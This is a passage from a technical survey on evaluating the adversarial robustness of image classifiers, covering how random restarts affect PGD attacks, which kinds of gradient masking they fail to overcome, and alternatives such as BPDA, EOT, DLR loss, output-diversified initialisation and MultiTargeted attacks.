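Only the last two columns isolate the effect of restarts. With logit squeezing on MNIST, using more and larger steps lowered measured robustness by 31.6 points, and adding restarts lowered it by another 34.0. On CIFAR-10, the change in steps lowered it by 20.0 points and the restarts by another 5.3. Adding restarts to the default attack might have given a different split, but Mosbach and colleagues don't report that combination.

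The MNIST figures for logit squeezing show how widely $p_i$ can vary. One tuned run left 39% of the images correctly classified, and 10,000 runs still left 5%. If every image had the same $p_i$ of 0.61, five runs would have left less than 1%. An image with $p_i = 0.0003$ has only a 5% chance of surviving 10,000 runs, so most of the remaining images probably have an even smaller $p_i$, and some may be truly robust.

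Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 restarts for individual images on the network with clean logit pairing. They marked a loss of $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, above which misclassification is guaranteed with ten classes, because the true class has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. For some images, only an unusually good starting point took the loss above this mark. Mądry and colleagues had found much narrower distributions, so the final losses of PGD do not concentrate on every network, and whether they do should be checked for each one.

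SPSA, which estimates gradients from loss values, did not remove the need for restarts. With one start on MNIST, it left 44.8% accuracy for clean logit pairing and 54.1% for logit squeezing. A single run of tuned PGD lowered accuracy further in both cases. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many local maxima visible in two-dimensional slices of the loss, where SPSA can also get stuck.

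Such plots are only a rough guide. A network trained on clean images with adversarial logit pairing had a local maximum at the input in the plotted slices, yet it kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST after 10,000 restarts. Mosbach and colleagues say it is unclear whether the extra accuracy from adversarial logit pairing comes from real robustness or from a distorted loss surface.

Restarts can also change which network appears more robust. On MNIST, adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training raised measured robustness by 1.1 points under one tuned run but lowered it by 2.3 points after 10,000 runs. A comparison based on a few restarts can therefore rank two networks in the wrong order when they are close.

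### Adversarially trained networks

On adversarially trained networks, the effect of restarts is often small enough to confuse with changes in steps or tuning. The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues separate two of these factors:

| Robust accuracy on MNIST | 1 restart | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Using 20 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 points with 100. Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered it by 1.4 points with one restart and by 1.1 with 20. Together, the two changes lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, close to the 4.2-point sum of their separate effects, so they caused errors on mostly different images.

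The effect of restarts is harder to isolate in later MNIST leaderboard results. The tuning by Gowal and colleagues described earlier lowered the network's accuracy from 89.62% to 89.03% while keeping to 100 steps and 50 restarts. They then used 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts and reached 88.21%. This further drop of 0.82 points took 360 times as much computation per surviving image. The steps and restarts increased together, so it's unclear which mattered.

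Gowal and colleagues conclude that restarts matter much more than the choice of loss on this network. Their evidence is a comparison with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at a different wrong class in each restart. With the same number of gradient evaluations, it left 88.43%, slightly more than ordinary PGD. They explain this by the network's uneven loss surface around the test images. (On CIFAR-10, by contrast, ordinary restarts stagnated while MultiTargeted broke more images.)

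Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) report a larger drop in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet, then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 8/255$ was 57.4% with 20 steps and 57.2% with 100. Marius Mosbach independently evaluated it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and found 52.9%.

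Restarts may not account for the whole 4.3-point gap, because Mosbach used only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. If he drew them at random, accuracy on them would typically differ from accuracy on the full set by about 1.5 points, so chance in the choice of images is unlikely to explain the entire gap but could explain a good part of it. His step size or implementation may also have differed. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give the accuracy of a single run on the same 1,000 images, which would have shown how much the restarts contributed. Even at 52.9%, the network was 7.1 points ahead of an ordinary adversarially trained one that had faced a weaker attack.

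More recent evidence also points to small effects on networks of this kind. The random jumps that Doldo and colleagues used in 2025 to leave cycles gained at most 0.34 points. But each attack had only 500 steps in total, so this is weak evidence about the effect of thousands of full restarts.

### Dividing a budget between steps and restarts

$R$ restarts of $K$ steps cost about $KR$ gradient evaluations for an image that survives. With a fixed budget, longer runs mean fewer of them. Let $p(K)$ be the chance that a run of $K$ steps breaks a given image. One run of $2K$ steps is better than two runs of $K$ steps when

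$$p(2K) > 1-\big(1-p(K)\big)^2 = 2p(K)-p(K)^2 .$$

For a hard image with a small $p(K)$, doubling the steps must therefore almost double $p(K)$ to be worthwhile. This can easily happen when runs are too short to cross the ball, because $p(K)$ may then be close to zero and restarts achieve almost nothing. Once runs have converged or entered a cycle, extra steps no longer raise $p(K)$, and the computation is better used on new starts.

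The network of Hendrycks and colleagues had probably reached that point, since five times as many steps lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. The logit-squeezing network on MNIST was far from it under the default attack. Taking more and larger steps from a single start fooled the network on another 31.6% of the images, so an evaluator who kept the default settings and put all the computation into restarts would have repeated a weak attack thousands of times.

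Gowal and colleagues say that more of both is always preferable when computation is unlimited, but that the best balance under a limited budget is unclear. They advise tuning the attack with one restart and then adding as many restarts as possible. This is practical, but it can favour the wrong settings. Suppose setting A breaks half of the images with probability 0.9 per run and never breaks the others, while setting B breaks the first half with probability 0.5 and the second half with probability 0.1. A looks better after one run, when it leaves 55% accuracy and B leaves 70%. After 50 runs, however, A still leaves 50%, while B leaves about 0.3%.

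That example is extreme, and the differences in published tests are much smaller. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran 100-step attacks with step sizes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. With 10 restarts, the smallest step gave the strongest attack, reducing accuracy to 43.4%, compared with 44.0% for the weakest. With 50 restarts, the smallest step was still the strongest, but the gap shrank from 0.6 to 0.2 points, with accuracies of 41.7% and 41.9%. An evaluator can guard against a bad choice of settings by comparing the best two or three again with about 20 restarts on a few hundred images before running the full test.

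If an Adam attack uses the schedule described earlier, an evaluator who shortens the run has to shorten the schedule too. Otherwise, a 200-step run stopped after 50 steps ends with the step size still at its initial value of 0.1, and the attack never makes its final small adjustments.

### Restarts against a randomised model

The formula for $R$ restarts assumes that the model always gives the same perturbed image the same label. Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, so the same image can get the right label on one pass and a wrong one on the next. If the evaluation counts an image as successfully attacked after a single error, restarts give the model more chances to make a random mistake.

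Suppose a randomised model misclassifies an unmodified image 2% of the time. An attack that runs the model 50 times without changing the image will produce at least one error with probability $1-0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$. The problem is worse if the attack checks the label after every step, as the algorithm given earlier does. Fifty restarts of 100 steps involve about 5,000 checks, so even an error rate of 0.1% would produce at least one error more than 99% of the time. Measured robust accuracy is normally an upper bound on the true figure, but counting any single error by a randomised model as a successful attack can push the measurement too low.

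ME-Net, a defence from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, is open to this problem. Before classifying an image, it deletes random pixels and fills them in with estimates based on the image's overall structure. The researchers counted the model as correct on an image only if none of the $R$ attacks fooled it. With steps of 2/255, going from 10 to 50 restarts reduced ME-Net's accuracy by 3.9 points, from 48.7% to 44.8%, while the deterministic comparison network lost 1.7 points. ME-Net also lost more than twice as much as that network at the other two step sizes.

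The larger drop could be due to chance errors or to a loss surface on which more images can be successfully attacked only from certain starts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues don't claim that chance errors were responsible. They suggest that adding restarts to training might reduce the drop, but consider the extra computation hard to justify.

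A better test separates the search from the final measurement. For each image, the evaluator picks the perturbation with the highest average margin over many random passes, then classifies the perturbed image again with fresh randomness and records how often the model is wrong. The fresh passes are necessary because the search will favour perturbations that happened to be lucky. The quantity to estimate is

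$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Pr\big(\text{the model classifies } x_i+\delta \text{ correctly}\big),$$

where the probability is over the model's own random choices. Any particular search again gives an upper bound, apart from sampling error in the final passes.

A defender can also reduce chance errors by taking a majority vote over several passes. If each pass is wrong 20% of the time, a vote of 11 passes is wrong about 1.2% of the time, so the chance of at least one wrong vote in 50 is still 44%. With 100 passes, the chance of a wrong vote is less than one in a billion. For ME-Net, a vote over ten random masks raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a 1,000-step attack from 52.8% to 54.2%, but the researchers did not repeat the restart test with voting.

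Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, add random noise to one of the network's internal layers and take a majority vote over 100 draws. They report that accuracy is stable under attacks with 1,000 steps and under attacks with 10 restarts. A vote of that size should remove nearly all chance errors on images where the model clearly prefers one class. But ten restarts are too few to find images that only one start in a thousand would break.

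## Which kinds of gradient masking do random starts leave in place?

A random start changes where the attack computes its first gradient. This helps against the curvature artefacts around the original image, because the gradients farther out are better. If the gradients are missing, noisy or misleading throughout the ball, nearly every run fails, so restarts add very little. The remedies for this kind of masking change how the attack obtains its gradient or which loss it differentiates.

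Several of the measurements below come from Uesato and colleagues, who replicated the original tests of published defences and then attacked the same defences with stronger methods. For defences that preprocess or randomise each image, the replicated tests attacked a substitute, such as the undefended classifier, instead of running PGD from random starts on the complete model. These results show that adversarial examples existed, but not how many of them random restarts would have found. For most kinds of masking, the argument against random starts rests on how the masking works. Direct measurements also exist for saturated losses and one differentiable defence.

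### Steps without a derivative

JPEG compression is a simple example of a shattered gradient. A defender compresses each image before classifying it, hoping to remove the perturbation. JPEG converts blocks of pixels into frequencies, scales them and rounds them to whole numbers. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except where the rounded value jumps, and there it is undefined, so backpropagation through it gives a gradient of exactly zero.

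A random start almost certainly lands on another flat part of the staircase, where the gradient is also zero. PGD then stays where it started, so a thousand restarts only test the image with a thousand samples of random noise.

Athalye and colleagues solve this with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). Let $g$ be the preprocessing step and $f$ the classifier, so that the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. The attack runs the real model forward, including $g$, but replaces $g$ with a differentiable approximation when it computes the gradient. Compression is meant to leave an image looking the same, so $g(x) \approx x$ and the simplest approximation is the identity function:

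$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out over many of them.

BPDA also works when a step inside the network is far from the identity. *Thermometer encoding* replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding jumps as the pixel value changes, and Athalye and colleagues replaced these jumps with ramps on the backward pass. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this encoding had kept 80% accuracy under its designers' own attack at $\epsilon = 0.031$, and BPDA reduced that to 30%. The same kind of adversarial training without the encoding gives 47%, so the encoding had weakened the network even though it appeared much more robust.

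SPSA avoids derivatives altogether. At the current image $u$, it draws a vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, evaluates the loss a small distance $c$ away in both directions, and estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{L(u + c\,v) - L(u - c\,v)}{2c}\; v .$$

SPSA estimates the gradient by averaging differences in the loss over many random vectors. JPEG compression rounds an image's frequency coefficients, which makes the derivative of the loss zero, but a finite change to every pixel pushes some coefficients across a rounding threshold and changes the loss. Uesato and colleagues tested JPEG compression on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2 out of 255. Perturbations made for the undefended classifier reduced accuracy to 15%, and SPSA run on the complete model, including the compression, reduced it to 0%.

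SPSA needs a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 random vectors per step for up to 100 steps, or about 1.6 million evaluations for an image that withstands the attack. Using fewer vectors can make a network look more robust than it is. On an undefended ImageNet network, SPSA with 256 vectors per step left 29% accuracy after 300 steps, while 8,192 vectors left 0%. With enough computation, SPSA is a useful check on PGD, although it isn't generally stronger. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SPSA left 51% accuracy, compared with 47% for the gradient-based attack, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

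Ordinary networks also contain functions with kinks, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) used BPDA to smooth these functions on the backward pass. On eight normally trained networks, this changed accuracy under PGD by less than half a percentage point, so these kinks are a minor concern for a PGD evaluation. Accuracy under FGSM dropped by 10 points on one network, probably because FGSM's single long step crosses more kinks.

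### Randomness inside the model

A randomized model gives a different gradient each time, even for the same image. One ImageNet defence enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330 and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. A single backward pass gives the gradient for one of them, and the model will probably use another when it next classifies the image.

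The model draws these combinations at random wherever the attack starts, so a new starting point gives equally noisy gradients. The remedy is to maximise the average loss over the model's random choices. With $t$ standing for one random transformation, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from $k$ samples:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x+\delta), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\delta L(t_i(x+\delta), y) .$$

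Athalye and colleagues call this *expectation over transformation* (EOT).

An attack that uses sign steps has to average the gradients before taking the sign. Suppose a pixel's gradient is $+3$ for 30% of the random choices and $-1$ for the other 70%. The average is $+0.2$, so the pixel should move up, but an attack that takes the sign of one sample at a time moves it down on 70% of its steps. Adam works better with single samples because its first moment averages recent gradients before the update and keeps their sizes.

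The designers of the resizing defence had attacked a fixed set of 21 combinations and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". When Uesato and colleagues replicated the 21-combination attack with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the model kept 36% accuracy. They then drew a fresh combination at every step, which averaged over combinations during the run, and accuracy fell to about 1%. The earlier perturbations had apparently fitted the 21 combinations too closely to work on the rest. Athalye and colleagues used a larger budget of 0.031 and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten passes.

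Some models pick one of several networks at random for each input. With only a few networks, an attacker can compute the average loss over them exactly. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proves that PGD on this average can still miss adversarial perturbations, even when the networks are linear.

A two-pixel example shows how this happens. Let $\epsilon = 1$, and suppose the model picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability. Their margin losses are

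$$L_1 = 3d_1 - d_2 - 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_2 = -d_1 + 3d_2 - 3 .$$

The perturbation $(1, -1)$ gives $L_1 = 1$ and fools the first classifier, so the model is wrong half the time. But the average margin is $d_1 + d_2 - 3$, whose gradient leads every random start to $(1, 1)$. Both margins there are $-1$, so neither classifier makes a mistake and every start fails. Random restarts do help if the attack averages cross-entropy instead, because this gives more weight to whichever classifier is closer to a mistake. Most starts then reach a perturbation that fools one of the two.

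Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the networks one at a time and keeps a change to the input if it doesn't raise the model's average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, randomised pairs of networks had appeared about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network, but under this attack they were less robust.

### Very long computations

Gradients can also vanish or explode when they are backpropagated through a long chain of operations, such as PixelDefend's search for a more probable image near each input. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the derivative of every step. If each step halves the gradient, a gradient of 1 shrinks to $2^{-150}$ after 150 steps, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. If each step doubles it, it overflows after 128 steps. A random start changes the input image but leaves the chain the same, so the gradient usually still vanishes or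 explodes.

SPSA needs only the output of the chain, so it could reduce PixelDefend's accuracy to about 10% in the test described earlier. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, replacing the whole search with the identity on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 9% at nearly the same budget. The two groups used different attacks and different implementations of the defence, so their close agreement is good evidence that little of the original robustness was real. Athalye and colleagues also found that combining PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier was no more robust than using the classifier alone.

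The forward pass must still run the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues approximated PixelDefend with the identity in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely. This setup attacks the undefended classifier, and PixelDefend's search can remove the resulting perturbation.

The attacker can also *reparameterise* the attack to search only over images that the defence leaves unchanged. If $h$ turns a code $z$ into such an image, then $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and the attacker can optimise $z$ through $f(h(z))$ without differentiating the long computation in $g$. In theory, this works against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generative network can produce. In practice, Defense-GAN finds that image by an imperfect search and changes images that should stay the same, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded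 on 45% of the digits. Knowing the type of masking therefore does not guarantee a complete attack.

Preprocessing defences can also look robust without any gradient masking. The denoising network described earlier had useful gradients, but the original test did not use them. Ordinary PGD on the combined network did, and it reduced the accuracy to zero.

Uesato and colleagues found a similar weakness in a detector that flags images with low probability under a generative model. The detector caught 99.7% of adversarial images made without taking it into account, while also flagging 1% of clean images. When they added the image's probability to the attack's objective and ran PGD as usual, the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

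### Saturated cross-entropy

The loss function can cause masking even in an undefended network. Suppose a two-class network classifies an image correctly and its logits are 40 apart. The wrong class then has a probability of about $e^{-40} \approx 4 \times 10^{-18}$. In 32-bit arithmetic the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about $10^{-7}$, so the computer rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1. The cross-entropy is then $-\log 1 = 0$.

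The gradient nearly disappears too. With respect to the two logits it should be

$$\big(p_y - 1,\; p_{\text{wrong}}\big) \approx \big(-4\times10^{-18},\; +4\times10^{-18}\big),$$

but the first entry rounds to zero. The second survives, because 32-bit numbers can be very small even though they can't represent a value that close to 1. As explained earlier, neither raw gradient steps nor Adam can make progress with a gradient this small.

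Sign steps may still move the input, but they follow only the half of the correct gradient that raises the wrong-class logit and ignore the half that lowers the true-class logit. When the gap between the two logits reaches about 87, the wrong-class probability drops below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision. Hardware often rounds smaller values to zero, and then sign steps stop as well.

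A random start rarely changes the logits enough to help. As calculated earlier, random noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically shifts a linear loss by about 1/96 of the largest possible change, if all pixels have equal influence. Suppose the best perturbation could change the logit gap by 50, enough to overturn a lead of 40. A random start would typically change it by only about half a unit, and the cross-entropy would still round to zero.

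Large gaps are weak evidence of robustness. Multiplying a network's logits by 10 turns a gap of 4 into a gap of 40 without changing any label, so every adversarial example remains. The margin loss avoids the saturation because its derivatives with respect to the logits don't shrink as the gap grows. But its gradient with respect to the image grows when the logits are scaled up, so an attack with raw gradient steps needs a different step size for each network.

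Croce and Hein introduced the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) loss in 2020 to remove this dependence on scale. With the logits sorted so that $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ and so on, it is

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j\ne y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

The numerator is the margin loss with its sign flipped, and the minus sign in front flips it back. Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10, so the loss doesn't change. For logits of 40, 0 and $-10$, with the first class correct, the loss is $-40/50 = -0.8$, and logits of 4, 0 and $-1$ give the same value. The formula needs at least three classes.

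Lee and Chandrakasan compared changing the loss with adding more random starts. Their networks were normally trained, without regularisation to keep the weights small. When PGD with cross-entropy failed on an image, they attacked it again using the second most likely class as the label in the loss, which makes the loss large and its gradient usable. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary attack as many random starts as the other procedure used evaluations. On one CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon = 4/255$, accuracy was 6.26% under the ordinary attack and 0.10% with the changed loss. On the other seven networks, the difference was at most 3.84 points.

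The most extreme measurements come from *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a study of voting machines. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter has filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. The task is easy, with two classes, and the networks became extremely confident. On a ResNet-20 trained on clearly blank or filled bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test images.

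They traced this to the final layer by calculating the gradient by hand for two images. It was zero for the image whose logits were 97.8 apart, but not for the one whose logits were 36.6 apart. They add that the faster, less precise number format PyTorch uses for convolutions on recent Nvidia hardware can make the problem worse.

Mahmood and colleagues then attacked with APGD and raised the budget to 255/255, which lets the attacker turn any image into any other. No classifier can withstand that, since the attacker can turn a blank bubble into a filled one. Yet when the attack used cross-entropy, this ResNet-20 still had 100% accuracy. On a second ResNet-20, whose training set included ambiguous marks, accuracy rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.4% at 255/255. Since there are only two classes, they replaced cross-entropy with the numerator of the DLR loss, which is the margin loss.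 Accuracy at 255/255 then fell to 0% on both networks.

At realistic budgets, the masking affected measured accuracy on only one of the two networks. With the better loss and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the first ResNet-20 still classified every image correctly, so the zero gradients had hidden no adversarial examples that the stronger attack could find. The second network's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 0%.

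Mahmood and colleagues considered using a random start to avoid zero gradients, but rejected it because zero gradients were so common that the attack could reach another after its first step. They don't report testing restarts. Lee and Chandrakasan had described zero gradients in normally trained networks five years earlier, although Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to observe them in classifiers without a defence.

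### A differentiable defence that resists PGD

The strongest evidence against relying on random starts comes from a defence with none of these features. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds its input to its output and normally helps gradients flow. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the denoiser adversarially for at most one epoch, with a tiny learning rate of around $10^{-6}$. The trained denoiser still passed images through almost unchanged, and the combined network was as accurate on clean images as the classifier alone.

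They ran 50-step PGD with five random restarts on the combined network. They also used AutoAttack, a popular collection of attacks. It includes two gradient attacks, APGD and FAB, as well as Square, which searches at random using only the network's outputs. They also ran PGD with BPDA, taking gradients from the classifier as if the denoiser were absent. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

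| Network with denoiser | No attack | PGD, five restarts | AutoAttack, gradient attacks | Square | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68% | 65% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

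These figures come from 500 images for each CIFAR dataset and 200 for ImageNet, so some are uncertain by up to nine points, but the gaps are far larger. Without the denoiser, ordinary PGD left at most 1% accuracy on the same five classifiers. The BPDA attack also used five restarts and took only ten steps, a fifth as many as ordinary PGD. Ordinary PGD therefore can't have failed for lack of steps, and five random starts were enough once the gradient was useful.

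Square broke most of the single networks without using gradients, so an evaluator who ran all of AutoAttack would have noticed the problem. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks into a model that used one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy under Square rose from 1% to 74%, while BPDA still reduced it to 3%. In a random search, it is hard to tell whether a change helped if the network may also have changed between queries.

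The overestimate of robustness was even larger when the ensemble used adversarially trained classifiers. One such ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square combined, but 18.2% under perturbations made for the classifiers without their denoisers.

Boytsov and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking and have strong evidence for it. Bypassing the denoiser's gradient exposes adversarial examples on nearly every image. Gradient-free attacks were also stronger than gradient attacks on the single networks, but weaker on ordinary adversarially trained networks. For example, PGD left an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 42% accuracy, while a version that estimated gradients from finite differences left it with 53%.

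The experiments don't establish why the gradients mislead the attack. Gradients recorded during PGD on one architecture included no infinite or undefined values. Only 10% to 30% of the values were below 0.01 in size, much as in a network without the denoiser, so the gradients hadn't generally vanished. The values were more spread out than in that network, with extremes 10 to 100 times larger or smaller. These measurements rule out the simplest numerical explanations and suggest that the gradients have a reasonable size but a poor direction.

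A function can be very close to the identity and still have a completely different derivative. Suppose a denoiser turns a pixel value $x$ into

$$x + 0.001\sin(5000x) .$$

The output never differs from the input by more than 0.001, but the derivative, $1 + 5\cos(5000x)$, swings between $-4$ and 6 and has the wrong sign at about 44% of points. A ball of radius 8/255 contains about 50 of these ripples, so a random start only moves the attack to a different ripple. BPDA ignores the ripples, and an attack that makes larger changes to the pixels mostly averages over them. Ripples like these could explain what Boytsov and colleagues observed. A natural first check would be how closely the gradient's direction with the denoiser matches its direction without it, which they don't report.

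The table compares these cases with the masking near the original image that a random start can escape.

| Kind of masking | Effect of random starts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading gradients only near the original image | Often escape it | A random start, or steps large enough to leave the region |
| Shattered gradients, as with JPEG | None, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere | BPDA or SPSA |
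| Stochastic gradients, as with random resizing | Do not reduce the noise | Average over the model's randomness; for a small ensemble, also attack its members one at a time |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients, as in PixelDefend | Little or none, because every start goes through the same long computation | BPDA, SPSA or reparameterisation |
| Saturated cross-entropy | Rarely change the logits enough | Margin loss, DLR loss or a different target class |
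| Misleading gradients throughout the ball, as with the differentiable denoiser | Very little; PGD with five restarts removed 1 to 3 points in the cases above | BPDA; gradient-free attacks if the model is not randomised |

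## What works better than more uniform random starts?

Changing each run's objective usually works better than drawing another uniform start, at least on adversarially trained classifiers of colour images. Repeated uniform starts can be redundant even when the gradients are accurate, because starts with very different pixels may give nearly the same logits, so every run begins by moving in nearly the same direction. The margin loss also pushes each run toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and the network may not predict that class anywhere in the ball.

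### Random directions in the logits

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much logits and gradients differ between uniform random starts, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Two starts for the same image were on average 1.42 apart in Euclidean distance, which matches the $45\epsilon$ calculated earlier. But their logits were only 0.38 apart, and the gradients at the two points had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

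Their remedy, *output-diversified initialisation* (ODI), spreads out the logits before the attack begins. For each restart it draws a vector $w$ with one random weight between $-1$ and 1 for every class, and looks for a perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; w \cdot z(x+\delta),$$

where $z(x+\delta)$ is the vector of logits. Starting from a uniform random perturbation, it takes two sign steps of size $\epsilon$:

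$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \epsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta \, w \cdot z(x+\delta))\big).$$

Two such steps are just enough to move any pixel from one side of the ball to the other. PGD then runs as usual from the resulting point. One draw of $w$ might raise the logits for "cat" and "ship", and the next might raise "frog" and lower "cat". On the same ResNet-18, ODI increased the average distance between the logits of two starts to 6.4 and reduced the cosine similarity of their gradients to 0.67. Much of this variety disappears during the attack. After 20 PGD steps, the logits were 1.09 apart with ODI and 0.57 apart with uniform starts.

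About half of the draws give the true class a positive weight, which can hinder the attack. This probably explains why a single ODI run broke fewer images than a single uniform run. After a few restarts, ODI broke more than uniform starts did.

Tashiro and colleagues then attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences with 20 PGD steps per run. Going from one uniform start to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Using 20 ODI starts instead of 20 uniform ones lowered it by a further 0.8 to 4.5 points on five of the defences and by 17.0 points on the sixth, from 56.5% to 39.5%. Both attacks used nearly the same amount of computation, since each ODI run needed 22 gradient evaluations instead of 20.

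On the networks of Mądry and colleagues, ODI lowered accuracy from 46.03% to 44.32% on CIFAR-10, but only from 90.31% to 90.06% on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues compared the logit gradients at 100 random points around each of ten test images and found that the CIFAR-10 networks were closer to linear than the MNIST networks. This casts doubt on Tashiro and colleagues' suggestion that ODI helps less on MNIST because the MNIST network is less non-linear. A more likely reason is that uniform starts are most redundant on a nearly linear network, where the gradient is almost the same everywhere. The gradient varies more across the ball on the MNIST network, so uniform starts there already lead in different directions.

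ODI still depends on useful gradients. When Tashiro and colleagues combined it with an attack that looks for the smallest Euclidean perturbation, the attack needed slightly larger perturbations on the MNIST network than it did with ordinary random starts (2.24 against 2.22 on average). They suspect gradient masking is the cause.

### One run for each wrong class

In the earlier three-class example, where only one of the two wrong classes can overtake the true one, two uniform starts succeed 75% of the time. Gowal and colleagues also give a harder version, in which that class has the higher logit of the two wrong classes only near one edge of the range. Two starts then succeed only 25% of the time, so each start has about a 13% chance of success. Reaching a 95% chance would take 21 starts.

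The problem can be much worse with thousands of pixels. Suppose wrong class A leads wrong class B by 0.2 at the original image, and the best perturbation could change this gap by 4.8. If the network is linear and 3,072 pixels have equal influence, a random start typically changes the gap by only $4.8/96 = 0.05$. Class B leads at the start only if the noise favors it by four standard deviations, which happens about once in 30,000 starts. Nearly every run therefore begins by raising class A. If B is the only class that can overtake the true one, and raising A never puts B ahead of A, thousands of restarts will fail.

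Gowal and colleagues avoid this with *MultiTargeted*, which gives each run a fixed target class $t$ and maximises

$$L_t = z_t - z_y .$$

Each later run uses a different wrong class, until the attack has tried them all. In both versions of the example, two runs are always enough, because each logit difference is a straight line and its gradient points to the correct edge from any start.

They prove a general version of this result. Suppose the logits are linear throughout the permitted set $S$, and $S$ is convex, as the l-infinity ball is even after clipping to the valid pixel range. Then one run for each wrong class finds a perturbation with the highest possible margin loss. The proof rests on the fact that two maximisations can be done in either order:

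$$\max_{\delta \in S}\, \max_{t \ne y}\, (z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \ne y}\, \max_{\delta \in S}\, (z_t - z_y) .$$

The left side is the problem that ordinary PGD is meant to solve with the margin loss. Because the margin is the maximum of several linear functions, it can have poor local maxima at the corners of the ball. Each inner problem on the right side has a single linear function, which has no poor local maxima on a convex set, so a run with enough steps solves it from any starting point, random or not. The best result over all the wrong classes is then the overall maximum.

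Real networks are not linear, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success on them, but adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close enough to linear for MultiTargeted to do well. Gowal and colleagues compared 180 ordinary restarts with MultiTargeted using 20 restarts for each of the nine wrong classes. Each restart had 1,000 steps, so both attacks could use up to 180,000 gradient evaluations per image.

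| Network | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that rewards accuracy on clean images and consistent predictions throughout the ball. The gaps are only 46 and 63 images out of 10,000, but ordinary restarts had stopped making progress. Combining the successes of all the attacks in the comparison gave an accuracy only 0.02 points lower than MultiTargeted alone, so the ordinary restarts found almost nothing that MultiTargeted had missed.

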